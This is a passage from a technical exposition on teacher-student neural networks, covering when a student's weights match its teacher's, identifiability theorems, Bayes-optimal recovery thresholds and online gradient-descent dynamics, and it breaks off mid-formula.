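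The average error over the training distribution can be smaller still. For standard normal inputs, (wᵢ − wᵢ*)·x has a root mean square of 0.01 whatever the input dimension, so the root mean square of the output error is at most 0.1. The generalisation error, which is half the mean square, is at most 0.005. A student with a generalisation error this small can still be off by 10 on an input far outside the distribution.

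How fast the error grows with distance depends on the activation. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the error of an active ReLU unit grows in proportion to the distance. A tanh unit levels off at +1 or −1, so the outputs of the student's and teacher's units converge unless their weighted inputs have opposite signs. Even then, the error of a tanh unit with output weight 1 cannot exceed 2.

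Errors in the other parameters add further terms. A bias error contributes at most |aᵢ| |bᵢ − bᵢ*|, which does not grow with the input. An output-weight error contributes |aᵢ − aᵢ*| times the unit's output, which for ReLU can grow with the input. In a deeper network, the weights of later layers multiply the errors of earlier ones. Still, on any bounded set of inputs, close enough parameters give close outputs.

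The effect of an input-weight error on the network's output depends on the size of the unit's output weight. An error of 0.01 in a unit with output weight 100 can change the output 100 times as much as the same error in a unit with output weight 1.

### Close outputs, distant weights

The reverse property, called inverse stability, is that two networks with nearly the same outputs have nearly the same parameters, after allowing for parameter changes that leave the function the same. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that this fails for every activation function in practical use. They showed that the outputs of a sequence of networks can shrink uniformly to zero while any weights that produce those outputs must grow without limit.

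Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give an example with two ReLU units:

g(x) = kσ(kx₁) − kσ(kx₁ − x₂/k²).

The two units are nearly identical, so their contributions to g almost cancel despite the large output weights. Their inputs differ by x₂/k², so after multiplication by k their outputs differ by at most |x₂|/k. With k = 100 and x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1, g never exceeds 0.01 in size. On (0.5, 0.5), the first unit contributes 5,000 and the second −4,999.995, which sum to 0.005.

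Any two-unit network that computes g must have large weights. The slope of g changes by k² = 10,000 across the fold of the first unit. This change equals the output weight times the input weights of the unit that makes the fold, so at least one of the two must be 100 or more in size. A network with all its weights at zero has almost the same outputs as g, but its parameters are therefore at least 100 away from any that compute g exactly.

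Zero is an odd teacher, but the same trick works for an ordinary one. Take

Teacher: σ(x₁ + x₂) + 100σ(100x₁) − 100σ(100x₁ − 0.0001x₂)

Student: σ(x₁ + x₂) + 100σ(100x₂) − 100σ(100x₂ − 0.0001x₁)

On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the teacher's output reaches about 2, and the student's output is always within 0.02 of the teacher's. But two of the teacher's three units respond almost only to x₁, while the corresponding student units respond almost only to x₂, so their weight vectors are nearly at right angles. This teacher meets Ramakrishnan's conditions for identifiability, so a student of the same size with zero error on all inputs would have to be a copy of it. An error of up to 0.02 on the square does not guarantee even that the corresponding weight vectors point in similar directions.

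The weights have to be large for this to happen. Suppose the teacher is an irreducible tanh network, and a sequence of students of the same size has parameters below some fixed limit and errors that shrink to zero on a square of inputs. Some of these students would approach a student with no error there, which Sussmann's theorem implies is a copy of the teacher. So for a given teacher and limit on the weights, a small enough error forces the student's parameters close to correct ones. This argument doesn't show how small the error must be, and the required error can be extremely small if the teacher has nearly identical units.

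Berner and colleagues looked for conditions that give an explicit bound. They first redefined closeness to include the slopes of the two functions as well as their values. The cancelling pair fails this test because, when k = 100, its slope is 10,000 in a strip at most a millionth wide between its two folds. But they found four situations in which even close slopes are not enough for such a bound.

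- A unit has nonzero input weights and an output weight of zero. It has no effect, but it may have to turn a long way before it can produce a new small term such as 0.01σ(x₂).
- Two units point in the same direction. The functions 2σ(x₁) and 2σ(x₁) + 0.01σ(x₂) are close, but a network that makes the first out of two copies of σ(x₁) has to turn one of them by a right angle to make the second.
- A network computes zero with pairs of units that point in opposite directions. Producing even a small extra term again requires some unit to move a fixed distance.
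- The student's weight vectors are the teacher's with their signs reversed, and the products of output and input weights nearly add up to zero. This is the ambiguity of networks A and B in approximate form. In the example that Berner and colleagues give, the outputs always differ by 3x₃ while the distance between the weights can be as large as one likes.

The assumptions of their positive theorem exclude all of these cases. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, in which each unit's largest input weight and largest output weight are equal in size, no two units point in the same direction, and the last two input weights of every unit are positive. If the slopes of two such networks never differ by more than δ, we can order their units so that no parameter differs by more than 4√δ. For example, if the slopes differ by at most 0.0001, the parameters differ by at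 most 0.04 after this reordering. The restrictions on signs and biases are less limiting than they seem, because adding one hidden unit and two constant inputs, 1 and −1, lets these networks compute everything that ordinary ones can.

The theorem is hard to use because the slopes must agree everywhere, including in thin regions that contain no data, while an ordinary training loss compares only output values at the training inputs. Petersen and colleagues also point out that a student can reach a very small loss while its parameters are far from the optimum. Since a small loss usually means small training steps, the student may then take very long to reach the optimum, even if no spurious local minimum is in the way.

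### What the inputs leave out

Even when all weights are small, a student can match the teacher's outputs with the wrong weights if the inputs leave out part of the space. Suppose the teacher is σ(x₁ + x₂) and x₂ is always zero in the input distribution. The student σ(x₁) then has zero training error and zero generalisation error. The two networks can still differ where x₂ is not zero. On (1, 1) the teacher outputs 2 and the student outputs 1, and on (1, 10) they output 11 and 1.

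The student σ(x₁ + cx₂) fits equally well for any value of c. Gradient descent changes an input weight in proportion to the corresponding input, so the weight on x₂ keeps its random starting value. More data of the same kind would not help, nor would replacing ReLU with tanh.

Inputs that spread in all directions are better, but with ReLU they also have to reach the places where the function changes slope. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use the example σ(x + a) − a, where σ is ReLU and a is positive. This function equals x when x is at least −a, and equals −a otherwise. Every value of a therefore gives the same outputs on inputs from 1 upwards, but on the input −10, a = 1 gives −1 and a = 5 gives −5.

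Their main theorem lists conditions under which agreement on a region does fix the parameters of a deep ReLU network. In each hidden layer, the weight vectors must be linearly independent, so no layer can have more units than the one before it. This excludes networks such as A, whose weight vectors sum to zero. Every unit's fold must run through the part of the space that inputs from the region reach, and it must still appear in the output after passing through the later layers. Folds from later layers must not join into a complete straight fold across the region, since they would then look like folds of the first layer.

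If two networks of the same shape both meet these conditions and agree throughout the region, their parameters are equal up to reordering and rescaling, and they therefore agree on all other inputs too. A student with zero generalisation error then also has zero out-of-distribution error, as long as the training distribution covers the region and the student meets the conditions as well as the teacher. A researcher can choose a teacher that meets them, but has to check the student after training.

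### Finite samples

The region in that theorem must have an interior, so it can't be a finite set of training inputs. For finite samples, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, use a weaker property called local identifiability. A network's parameters are locally identifiable from a sample if every sufficiently close parameter setting with the same outputs on that sample is a rescaling of them.

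Their test first fixes one outgoing weight of each hidden unit, which removes the freedom to rescale. The number of free parameters is then the total minus the number of hidden units. The test computes the derivative of every output on the sample with respect to every free parameter and arranges the derivatives in a matrix. If the rank of the matrix, which is its number of linearly independent columns, equals the number of free parameters, then every small change other than rescaling alters some output, and the network is locally identifiable.

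A network with a single unit, σ(wx + b) + c, is enough to test this. Its outgoing weight is fixed at 1, and the teacher has w = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.

| Input | Derivative for w | Derivative for b | Derivative for c |
|--|--|--|--|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three columns are independent, so these three inputs determine the three parameters locally. If we replace −1 with 3, the unit is active on all the inputs and the last two columns become identical. We can then raise b and lower c by the same amount without changing any output in the sample. This is the same ambiguity as in σ(x + a) − a.

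The sample must contain at least as many output numbers as there are free parameters. The network with layers of 10, 5, 20 and 1 has 171 free parameters and a single output, so it needs at least 171 examples. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also give a necessary condition for a network to be identifiable from the sample. Checking it requires computing the rank of a much larger matrix, with a column for every path through the network, and they leave open how to do this efficiently.

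Local identifiability means only that no other nearby parameters give the same outputs. Network A has ten free parameters and is locally identifiable from ten well-chosen inputs, but network B gives the same outputs as A on every input.

### When small gradients force a match

These results concern outputs, whereas *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2020) assumes that training has made the gradients small at each individual training input. The students are ReLU networks, or leaky ReLU networks, whose units let through a small fraction of negative values. Each student layer has at least as many units as the corresponding teacher layer. The theorem shows when small gradients lead to specialisation, in which student units align with particular teacher units.

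In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the gradient signal reaching a hidden unit is its output weight times the error on that input if the unit is active, and zero if it is off. So if the gradient is zero at every point of an open region, the student has no error at every point in the region where a student unit with a nonzero output weight is active. If a teacher unit's fold passes through that part of the region, the student must have a fold in the same place, by the uniqueness argument for ReLU networks.

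Tian measures alignment by the difference in bias and the sine of the angle between the weight vectors. The sine is also zero when the vectors point in opposite directions, so a student unit can count as aligned if it has the teacher unit's fold but is active on the other side, as in the earlier example of σ(−x) + x. It is therefore safest to read the theorem as a result about folds. Tian also proves that when student units match no teacher unit and enough other student units are active along their folds, their output weights are zero or cancel among units that share a fold.

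The version for finite data needs augmentation. For every training input, one adds copies shifted by a small step forwards and backwards along each coordinate. Three points in a row reveal a fold, because the middle output of a straight function is exactly the average of the outer two. The data must also include enough inputs close to each teacher fold, and no two teacher units may be nearly aligned. Then, if d is the number of inputs, K the number of hidden units in the two networks together and α the product of the relevant student and teacher output weights, a gradient below

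αε / (5K^{3/2}√d)

at every augmented input guarantees a student unit within ε of the teacher unit, both in bias and in the sine of the angle.

With ten units in each network, 100-dimensional inputs, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires the gradient to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at every input. The number of examples needed before augmentation grows like K^{5/2}d²/ε, which is about 1.8 billion here, ignoring a constant factor that could raise or lower the figure. Shifting the inputs along the teacher's weight vectors reduces the number needed by a factor of d, but this requires knowing the teacher's weights. For deeper networks, the theorem covers only the lowest layer, and the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with depth because the folds of later layers break into so many pieces.

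The factor α also means that teacher units with large output weights are matched first, while the gradient is still fairly large. A teacher unit with a tiny output weight may still have no matching student unit at the same gradient.

Small gradients can guarantee something that small errors do not because the gradient signal to a hidden unit is the error multiplied by that unit's output weight. If a student has a cancelling pair like the one above, with output weights of ±100, its error on an input can be only 0.01 while the gradient signal to those units has size 1. The theorem applies to any student that satisfies the gradient condition, but it does not show that training produces such a student. In Tian's experiments, students of the same size as the teacher often got stuck with some teacher units unmatched, even though they had enough units to fit the teacher perfectly.

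### Zero error from a finite sample

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* drops training altogether. Instead, the student's parameters are a random draw from all the settings that fit the training examples perfectly. Let D be the number of student parameters, and let D₀ be the dimension of the teacher-equivalent set, meaning the number of independent directions in which one can move within it. Once the sample has at least

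D − D₀ + 1

examples, the generalisation error of the draw is exactly zero with probability one.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Some perfect fits match the teacher on every input, while others, the wrong fits, match it only on the training examples. The first example imposes one equation on the D parameters, which leaves a set of fits of dimension D − 1. If the networks are analytic, as tanh networks are, two different functions can agree only on a set of inputs with probability zero. Each new random example therefore almost surely rules out any given wrong fit, along with enough neighbouring ones to lower the dimension of the set of wrong fits by at least one.

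The right fits match every example, so they keep their D₀ dimensions. After D − D₀ + 1 examples, the wrong fits have at most D₀ − 1 dimensions. There may still be infinitely many of them, but they make up a zero share of the perfect fits, just as a curve on a surface has zero area.

In linear regression with d weights, only the teacher's weights give the correct outputs as long as the inputs vary in every direction, so D₀ = 0 and the threshold is d + 1 examples. But d examples are enough if their inputs are linearly independent, because they already determine the weights. For example, if the teacher is 2x₁ − x₂, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have labels 1 and 3, and only the weights 2 and −1 fit both.

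For nonlinear models, the extra example can matter. Suppose the student computes θx + θ²x², where θ is its only parameter, and the teacher has θ = 1. The input 1 has the label 2, which both θ = 1 and θ = −2 fit, so a random draw from the parameters that fit could pick either. On the input 2, the teacher outputs 6 and the student with θ = −2 outputs 12, so only θ = 1 fits both examples.

A student larger than its teacher can need fewer examples than it has parameters. The six-unit tanh student from the previous section has 19 parameters, and its teacher has two units. Each of the four surplus units can have an output weight of zero and any input weight and bias, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 free dimensions, so 19 − 8 + 1 = 12 examples are enough. With 100 inputs and a four-unit teacher, a four-unit student has 409 parameters and a threshold of 410. A student with 1,000 units has 102,001 parameters,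 but its threshold is only 1,406, because each additional unit adds 102 parameters and 101 free dimensions. For deep linear networks, whose activation is the identity, the bound is the number of the teacher's parameters plus one, regardless of the student's size.

If the inputs cover an open region, the uniqueness results for tanh also imply that the out-of-distribution error is zero and that the student contains every unit of an irreducible teacher. When the input dimension is at least two, the largest part of the teacher-equivalent set consists of students with one copy of each teacher unit and surplus units with an output weight of zero. A student drawn at random from the set almost surely has this form.

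The theorem requires noise-free labels, because the teacher itself would not fit a noisy sample. The inputs must come from a continuous distribution. If x₂ is always zero, for example, the theorem can give a guarantee only on the line x₂ = 0. The activation must also be analytic, which excludes ReLU. If σ is ReLU, σ(x) and σ(x) + σ(x − 3) agree on every input below 3, so a new example can fail to distinguish them, and usually will if the inputs are standard normal.

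The last assumption, that the fit is random, is the hardest to relate to practice. Gradient descent starts from a particular point and could end in the zero-volume subset of perfect fits. The case for applying the theorem to trained networks rests on earlier experiments in which stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, behaved much like random sampling from the perfect fits.

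Real training also stops short of a perfect fit. The same paper extends the theorem to parameters drawn at random from within a small distance ε of the perfect fits. With the same number of examples, the generalisation error is then at most (qε)², where q limits how fast the outputs change with the parameters. The probability that this bound fails is of order ε and includes a constant that the proof doesn't determine. If much more of the parameter space lies near the wrong fits than near the right ones, ε may have to be extremely small before the guarantee is useful.

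In accompanying experiments, the researchers guessed parameters at random until the training loss fell below 0.01, and repeated this to collect 1,000 near-perfect fits for each sample size. For linear networks with two, four and six layers, the test losses were consistent with the bound. An experiment on handwritten digits was also consistent with it, but is weaker evidence for three reasons. The digits have no known teacher, the researchers had to estimate the threshold from 30,000 trained networks, and the main run used a standard training algorithm because random guessing would have taken too much computing time.

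## Calculations of what an ideal learner could recover from limited data

The uniqueness theorems assume perfect agreement on every input, and the finite-sample theorems assume labels without noise. Theorists calculate the typical error and overlap that an ideal learner would achieve by making the best possible use of a given number of examples. No training method can have a lower average error, so the results also serve as a benchmark for trained students.

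### How the calculations work

The teacher has d inputs and k hidden units, and the learner sees n training examples. The teacher's weights are drawn at random from a known distribution, often a normal one, and the inputs are standard normal. The Bayes-optimal learner knows the architecture, the weight distribution and the amount of label noise, but not the weights. It uses this knowledge to give every possible teacher a probability based on how well that teacher fits the examples. These probabilities form the posterior distribution. For a new input, the learner averages the outputs of all possible teachers, weighted by their probabilities, which minimises the expected squared error.

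The ideal learner's prediction is an average over many networks, so a single student usually can't reproduce it. A student drawn at random from the posterior has exactly twice the ideal learner's squared error.

Nobody can compute this average directly for a large network, but the problem also gets simpler as the network grows. An overlap averages d products, so its random fluctuations shrink as d grows. Theorists study the limit where n and d go to infinity together at a fixed rate. In this limit, almost every student drawn from the posterior has the same overlaps with the teacher, and the error depends only on these overlaps. Their values maximise a function called the free entropy, which weighs how well students with given overlaps fit the data against how many such students there are.

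Deriving the free entropy is the hard part. The replica method from statistical physics usually gives the right formula but doesn't prove it. The cavity method, which isolates one piece of the system and treats the influence of everything else as random noise, is also heuristic in most of the cases below. Theorems exist for a few of these networks, and for the others the evidence is that simulations agree with the formulas.

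### Networks with few hidden units

The committee machine is a network that outputs the sign of the sum of its hidden sign units. Physicists calculated its optimal error heuristically in the early 1990s. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) proved the replica formula for a fixed number of hidden units and many inputs, under one technical assumption that they did not prove. Their theorem covers smooth activations, and they argue that approximation extends it to the sign function. Their rigorous result about overlaps also requires giving the learner a tiny amount of extra information about the weights.

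For a teacher with two hidden units and normally distributed weights, the ideal learner's best estimates of the two units are identical below about 2.04 examples per input. The learner predicts better than chance, but it treats the teacher as if it had one unit pointing in a direction between the two. Above 2.04, the estimates separate, each aligns with its own teacher unit, and the error falls quickly. This change is called specialisation. A network with 10,000 inputs has 20,000 weights and starts to specialise at about 20,400 examples. This transition doesn't occur when the teacher has a single unit or the activations are linear.

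Aubin and colleagues also tested approximate message passing, a fast algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of each weight using its current estimates of the others. In the case above, it reached the ideal error. If every weight is +1 or −1, however, the ideal learner's error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.54 examples per input, while the algorithm needs about 1.99. Between these values there is a statistical-to-computational gap, where the data contain enough information to identify the teacher but the algorithm fails to find it.

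The gap is much larger when there are many hidden units. Up to about 7.65 examples per weight, the ideal learner's error stays near 0.28, compared with 0.5 for a learner without data. The error formula gives this value, arccos(2/π)/π, for a learner that knows the sum of the teacher's weight vectors exactly but nothing else about individual units. At about 7.65 examples per weight, the ideal learner specialises and its error drops suddenly. Message passing stays at 0.28, and with k hidden units and d inputs it would need at least on the order of k²d examples to do better. With 100 hidden units and 10,000 inputs, the ideal learner needs about 7.65 million examples, while k²d is 100 million, although the constant in front of k²d is unknown.

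Theorists widely conjecture that no fast algorithm beats message passing in problems of this kind, but there is at least one exception. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) reviews the case of a single hidden unit with a squared output and no noise. One example per input dimension is enough information to recover the weights. Message passing needs about 1.13 examples per dimension, while another fast algorithm needs only 1 but fails when the labels contain noise.

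Ordinary training picks one student that fits the data, instead of averaging over all the students that do. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the replica method to calculate the typical error of students that minimise the training error plus a penalty on large weights. The networks have many hidden units but far more inputs, and the student is given the teacher's output weights.

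The calculations give three kinds of solution. In the first, all student units are equally correlated with all teacher units. In the second, the student has specialised. In the third, called memorisation, the training data push each student unit towards a particular direction that isn't the direction of any teacher unit, so the student fits the examples but generalises poorly. When the labels are noise-free, the ideal learner doesn't memorise, and its error vanishes once there is at least one example per weight.

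Nwemadji and colleagues compared the theory with training on a teacher with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs, or 5,000 weights. Gradient descent reached the specialised solution at about 2.3 examples per weight (11,500 examples) for ReLU, and at about 2.5 (12,500 examples) for erf, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh. Both figures are higher than the theory predicts, even for students of this kind. Each result comes from one dataset and one random start. With noisy labels, making the penalty on large weights stronger than the value that matches the teacher's weight distribution delays specialisation, and a strong enough penalty prevents it.

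### Hidden layers as wide as the input

If the hidden layer is about as wide as the d-dimensional input, the teacher has on the order of d² weights. In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023) calculated that when the number of examples is only proportional to d, the ideal learner does no better than a kernel method, which fits a linear model to features chosen in advance. They found evidence that feature learning starts at around d² examples.

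That estimate applies to teachers whose hidden units all matter about equally. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, allow some units to matter much more than others. Their teacher computes

y = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + vₖσ(wₖ·x) + noise,

where k is proportional to d and n is much larger than d. The weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The output weights are in decreasing order, their squares add up to 1, and the learner knows them. The noise has variance Δ. The activation must have no quadratic component, which means that σ(z) is uncorrelated with z² when z is standard normal. Odd activations such as tanh satisfy this. The activation may have a linear component, but it doesn't affect the result, because with so many examples a linear regression can estimate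 its contribution and subtract it.

To find out whether the learner can recover feature i, Nguyen and Barbier isolate that feature's contribution to the label. The learner subtracts its best prediction of what the other features contribute. What remains is feature i, the label noise, and the learner's uncertainty about the other features. They treat this uncertainty as additional normal noise, with a variance of about ε, the learner's own mean squared error. The problem then reduces to finding a single unit of strength vᵢ in noise of variance Δ + ε. Its difficulty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

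snrᵢ = (n/d)·vᵢ² / (Δ + ε).

The overlap qᵢ between the learner's estimate and the teacher's unit is the value of q from 0 up to 1 that maximises

snrᵢ·g(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

Here g(q) is the average of σ(z₁)σ(z₂) when z₁ and z₂ are standard normal with correlation q. The first term increases as agreement with the data improves. The rest is negative and reflects how few directions lie close to the teacher's.

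For the cubic activation σ(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, g(q) = q³. At small q, the reward is proportional to q³ and the penalty is about q²/2, so at any signal-to-noise ratio the penalty is larger when q is small enough. At a ratio of 1.4, the function has a peak at q = 0 and a lower one at q = 0.61, so the best value is q = 0. The two peaks are equally high at a ratio of about 1.456. At this threshold, the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65, so the learner goes directly from knowing nothing about the feature to having a fairly good estimate of it. The overlap then rises to 0.67 at a ratio of 1.5 and 0.97 at a ratio of 10.

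Whether this jump occurs depends on the activation. In the same single-unit problem, Nguyen and Barbier find no threshold for ReLU and an overlap that grows continuously from zero for the absolute value.

The error in turn depends on the overlaps:

ε = v₁²(g(1) − g(q₁)) + … + vₖ²(g(1) − g(qₖ)).

The overlaps determine ε, ε determines the signal-to-noise ratios, and those ratios determine the overlaps, so all three come from solving the equations together. As n grows, the strongest feature crosses the threshold first, then the second strongest, and so on. Each crossing lowers the error, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio of the remaining features. A plot of the error against n therefore looks like a staircase.

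The number of features above the threshold is the effective width, k_c. Each learned feature has d weights to estimate, which adds an error of order d/n, and each unlearned feature i adds an error of order vᵢ². The total is of order

k_c·d/n + (the sum of vᵢ² over the unlearned features).

Suppose vᵢ is proportional to 1/i^β, with β greater than 1/2. The n/d needed to reach the threshold for feature i then grows like i^(2β), so k_c grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)). The two parts of the error are of the same order, and their sum is of order k_c·d/n.

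With β = 1, the effective width grows like the square root of n/d. Four times as many examples therefore double the number of learned features, and k_c·d/n changes by a factor of 2/4, so the error halves. For the cubic activation, with k = d = 5,000 and Δ = 1, solving the equations gives these values:

| Examples per input, n/d | Features learned, k_c | k_c·d/n | Mean squared error, ε |
|--|--|--|--|
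| 400 | 12 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| 6,400 | 51 | 0.008 | 0.020 |

The teacher's noise-free output has variance 1, so an error of 0.020 is 2% of it. The law holds only up to a constant factor, and here the error is about two and a half times k_c·d/n.

The pattern continues until n is on the order of k^(2β)·d, when the learner has recovered every feature. After that, k_c stays at k, and quadrupling the number of examples cuts the error to a quarter. If all the output weights are equal, every feature reaches the threshold at the same time, when n is on the order of kd, so there is no staircase.

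With two hidden layers of widths k₁ and k₂, the ideal learner recovers nothing from fewer than about k₁d examples, whatever the output weights. It then learns the first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump, since neither layer can be learned without the other. Well above that point, the error is of order k₁d/n. Nguyen and Barbier derive this from a formula they adapted from earlier replica calculations.

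### How far the simulations support the staircase

Nguyen and Barbier describe their derivation as non-rigorous. It assumes that the overlaps settle at fixed values and that the leftover uncertainty behaves like Gaussian noise. They checked the results by sampling students from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based method. The main test had 200 inputs, 100 hidden units, the activation tanh(2x), Δ = 0.04 and β = 0.3. Averages over nine runs agreed well with the predicted errors and overlaps. Further tests with β = 0.7, with exponentially decaying output weights and with output weights of similar size also agreed, using 16 runs each.

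However, the sampler started with its first k_c weight vectors equal to the teacher's. It could take exponentially long to reach the right region from a random start. The simulations therefore show that a student placed at the teacher's features stays near them with the predicted overlap. They don't confirm the value of k_c or show that training can find these features.

In the cubic example, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.4, the ideal learner's overlap is zero, but a sampler that starts at the teacher could stay near the second peak at 0.61. Such a sampler could therefore agree with the teacher even though the data don't reveal the feature.

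In a separate test, Nguyen and Barbier trained students of different widths from random starts with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The teacher again had 200 inputs and 100 tanh(2x) units, now with β = 1 and Δ = 0.01. Each student trained for 10,000 passes over the data, and the results were averaged over nine runs. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of the teacher's width. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the student's width up to a critical width, then rose. They attribute the rise to the extra units, which fit noise in directions that the data don't determine.

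When the student's width was close to the predicted k_c or to the best width found by search, the error fell with n at about the predicted rates. But even at the largest sample sizes, the student had not learned roughly the weakest 5% of the features. The cause could be a statistical-to-computational gap or the training settings, and the experiments can't distinguish the two. A gap would not be surprising, because the cubic single-unit problem is equivalent to one in which fast algorithms are known to fall short of the information limit.

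A student with 30 units is too small to recover all the parameters of a teacher with 100, but it can predict better than a student large enough to hold them all.

### Quadratic units

Nguyen and Barbier exclude activations with a quadratic component, and Maillard and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the activation is the square. Their teacher's output, without noise, is the average of (wⱼ·x)²/d over its k hidden units. Expanding the squares gives

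f(x) = x·Sx / d,

where S is the average of the k matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ. The learner needs only S to predict the output, and, as with the rotated squares, rotating the hidden units among themselves doesn't change S.

If the labels are noise-free and k is at most d, the ideal learner's error reaches zero at about

n = kd − k²/2

examples. With 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, this is 3,750 examples, although the network has 5,000 weights. To leading order, the missing 1,250 is the number of independent ways to rotate 50 units among themselves, which is exactly 50 × 49/2 = 1,225. The theorem about random perfect fits gives nearly the same number, 5,000 − 1,225 + 1 = 3,776, by a different argument. For hidden layers at least as wide as the input, the threshold stays at d²/2.

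At the threshold, the learner can recover S exactly. If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, S also determines the subspace that the teacher's weights span. But a student drawn from the posterior is a random rotation of the teacher. In the example with 50 units, a student unit and a teacher unit typically have an overlap of about ±0.17, compared with ±0.1 for two unrelated weight vectors. More data would not increase the overlap, because the error is already zero.

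There is also no sign of a statistical-to-computational gap here. Maillard and colleagues built a fast algorithm that combines message passing with matrix denoising, and it matched the ideal error in every case they evaluated. Ordinary gradient descent also did surprisingly well with d = 100 or 200 and half as many hidden units. With noise-free labels, its error was about twice the ideal learner's, which is what a random draw from the posterior would give. Averaging the predictions from 64 random starts brought the error close to the ideal. With noisy labels, even the averaged predictions fell short of the ideal. Any explanation of why gradient descent behaves like random sampling in the noise-free case is still conjecture.

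Maillard and colleagues derived their formula with the replica method and sketched a proof that relied on two conjectures. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) has since proved the formula for a teacher with a small amount of extra noise in its output.

### Activations that mix both kinds of information

Many activations, including ReLU, have a quadratic component as well as higher-order ones. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied networks with such activations, with k proportional to d and n proportional to d². They found two phases. With few examples, the ideal learner recovers only combinations of the teacher's weights, such as S, and the error doesn't depend on whether the weights are normally distributed or all ±1. With enough examples, the student's units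 align with individual teacher units, and the error falls faster.

A purely quadratic network with normally distributed weights never enters the second phase. With weights of ±1 it can, because rotating the teacher's units almost never produces another set of weights that are all ±1. So knowing what kind of weights to expect can make a teacher recoverable when its outputs alone are not enough.

The theory is an approximation, but it agrees with Monte Carlo simulations. The second phase may be unreachable in practice. For ±1 weights, the sampler that Barbier and colleagues tried got stuck before it specialised. For normal weights, Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sometimes found the specialised solution, but for some teachers the time this took grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The evidence of difficulty was weaker for some choices of output weights.

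### What a low error implies about recovery

For the teachers that Nguyen and Barbier study, the ideal learner's error limits how badly it can know each feature. Every term in the formula for ε is at least zero, so

vᵢ²(g(1) − g(qᵢ)) ≤ ε.

In the last row of the table, ε is 0.020. The strongest feature has v₁² of about 0.61, so its overlap must be at least 0.989. From the sixth feature on, vᵢ² is below 0.020, so the error alone does not guarantee any overlap. According to the full equations, the learner has recovered 51 features and has zero overlap with the other 4,949. It therefore explains 98% of the variance of the teacher's output after recovering about 1% of the teacher's features.

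The missing features hardly matter for normal inputs, but they can dominate the teacher's output on others. Suppose an input has the usual length, √5,000 or about 71, and points along the weight vector of the hundredth feature. All the other teacher units receive zero, and the hundredth alone produces an output of about 1,100. The ideal learner has no information about this direction, so its prediction stays of order 1, the usual size of the teacher's output. With tanh units, the error would be far smaller.

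With a quadratic teacher, by contrast, an ideal learner that knows S gives the right output on every input, including inputs from other distributions, even though it has not identified any hidden units.

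## Calculations of how gradient descent aligns a student with its teacher

Gradient descent starts from one random student and changes it a little at a time. For networks with few hidden units and many inputs, theorists can calculate how this training proceeds. Their calculations show that the error can fall most of the way to zero before any student unit lines up with a teacher unit.

### From weights to overlaps

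The calculations mostly assume one-pass training, also called online training, in which every update uses one new example and no example comes back. Suppose the teacher has M hidden units and the student has K, and scale the inputs so that student unit k receives uₖ = wₖ·x/√d and teacher unit m receives tₘ = wₘ*·x/√d. Let e be the student's output minus the label, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. A step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

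−(η/√d)·aₖσ′(uₖ)·e·x,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. Taking the dot product with wₘ* and dividing by d gives the change in the overlap Rₖₘ between student unit k and teacher unit m:

−(η/d)·aₖσ′(uₖ)·e·tₘ.

The input now appears only through the values uₖ and tₘ. If the inputs are standard normal, these values follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and their covariances are the overlaps: Q between pairs of student units, R between student and teacher units, and T between pairs of teacher units. The average change in an overlap therefore depends only on the current overlaps and output weights. Each example contributes a change of order 1/d, so the randomness averages out over many examples. With α examples per input, the overlaps follow these differential equations in the limit of large d:

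dRₖₘ/dα = −η aₖ⟨σ′(uₖ) e tₘ⟩

dQₖₗ/dα = −η aₖ⟨σ′(uₖ) e uₗ⟩ − η aₗ⟨σ′(uₗ) e uₖ⟩ + η² aₖaₗ⟨σ′(uₖ)σ′(uₗ) e²⟩

The angle brackets stand for averages over new examples. T stays constant because the teacher does not change. The η² term arises because each update also adds some length to the student's weights in directions unrelated to the teacher. If training also changes the output weights, a third equation describes them. For two student units, two teacher units and 10,000 inputs, the equations track seven changing overlaps instead of the student's 20,000 input weights.

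*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) used equations of this kind for any number of student and teacher units. Goldt and colleagues proved that over any fixed number of examples per input dimension, the expected gap between the real overlaps and those the equations predict shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The theorem requires the activation and its first and second derivatives to be bounded, so it covers tanh but not ReLU.

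Saad and Solla chose the activation σ(z) = erf(z/√2) because the averages then have exact formulas. The average product of two such units is 2/π times an arcsine, and so the generalisation error is

ε = (1/π) × [ Σ aₖaₗ arcsin(Qₖₗ / √((1 + Qₖₖ)(1 + Qₗₗ)))

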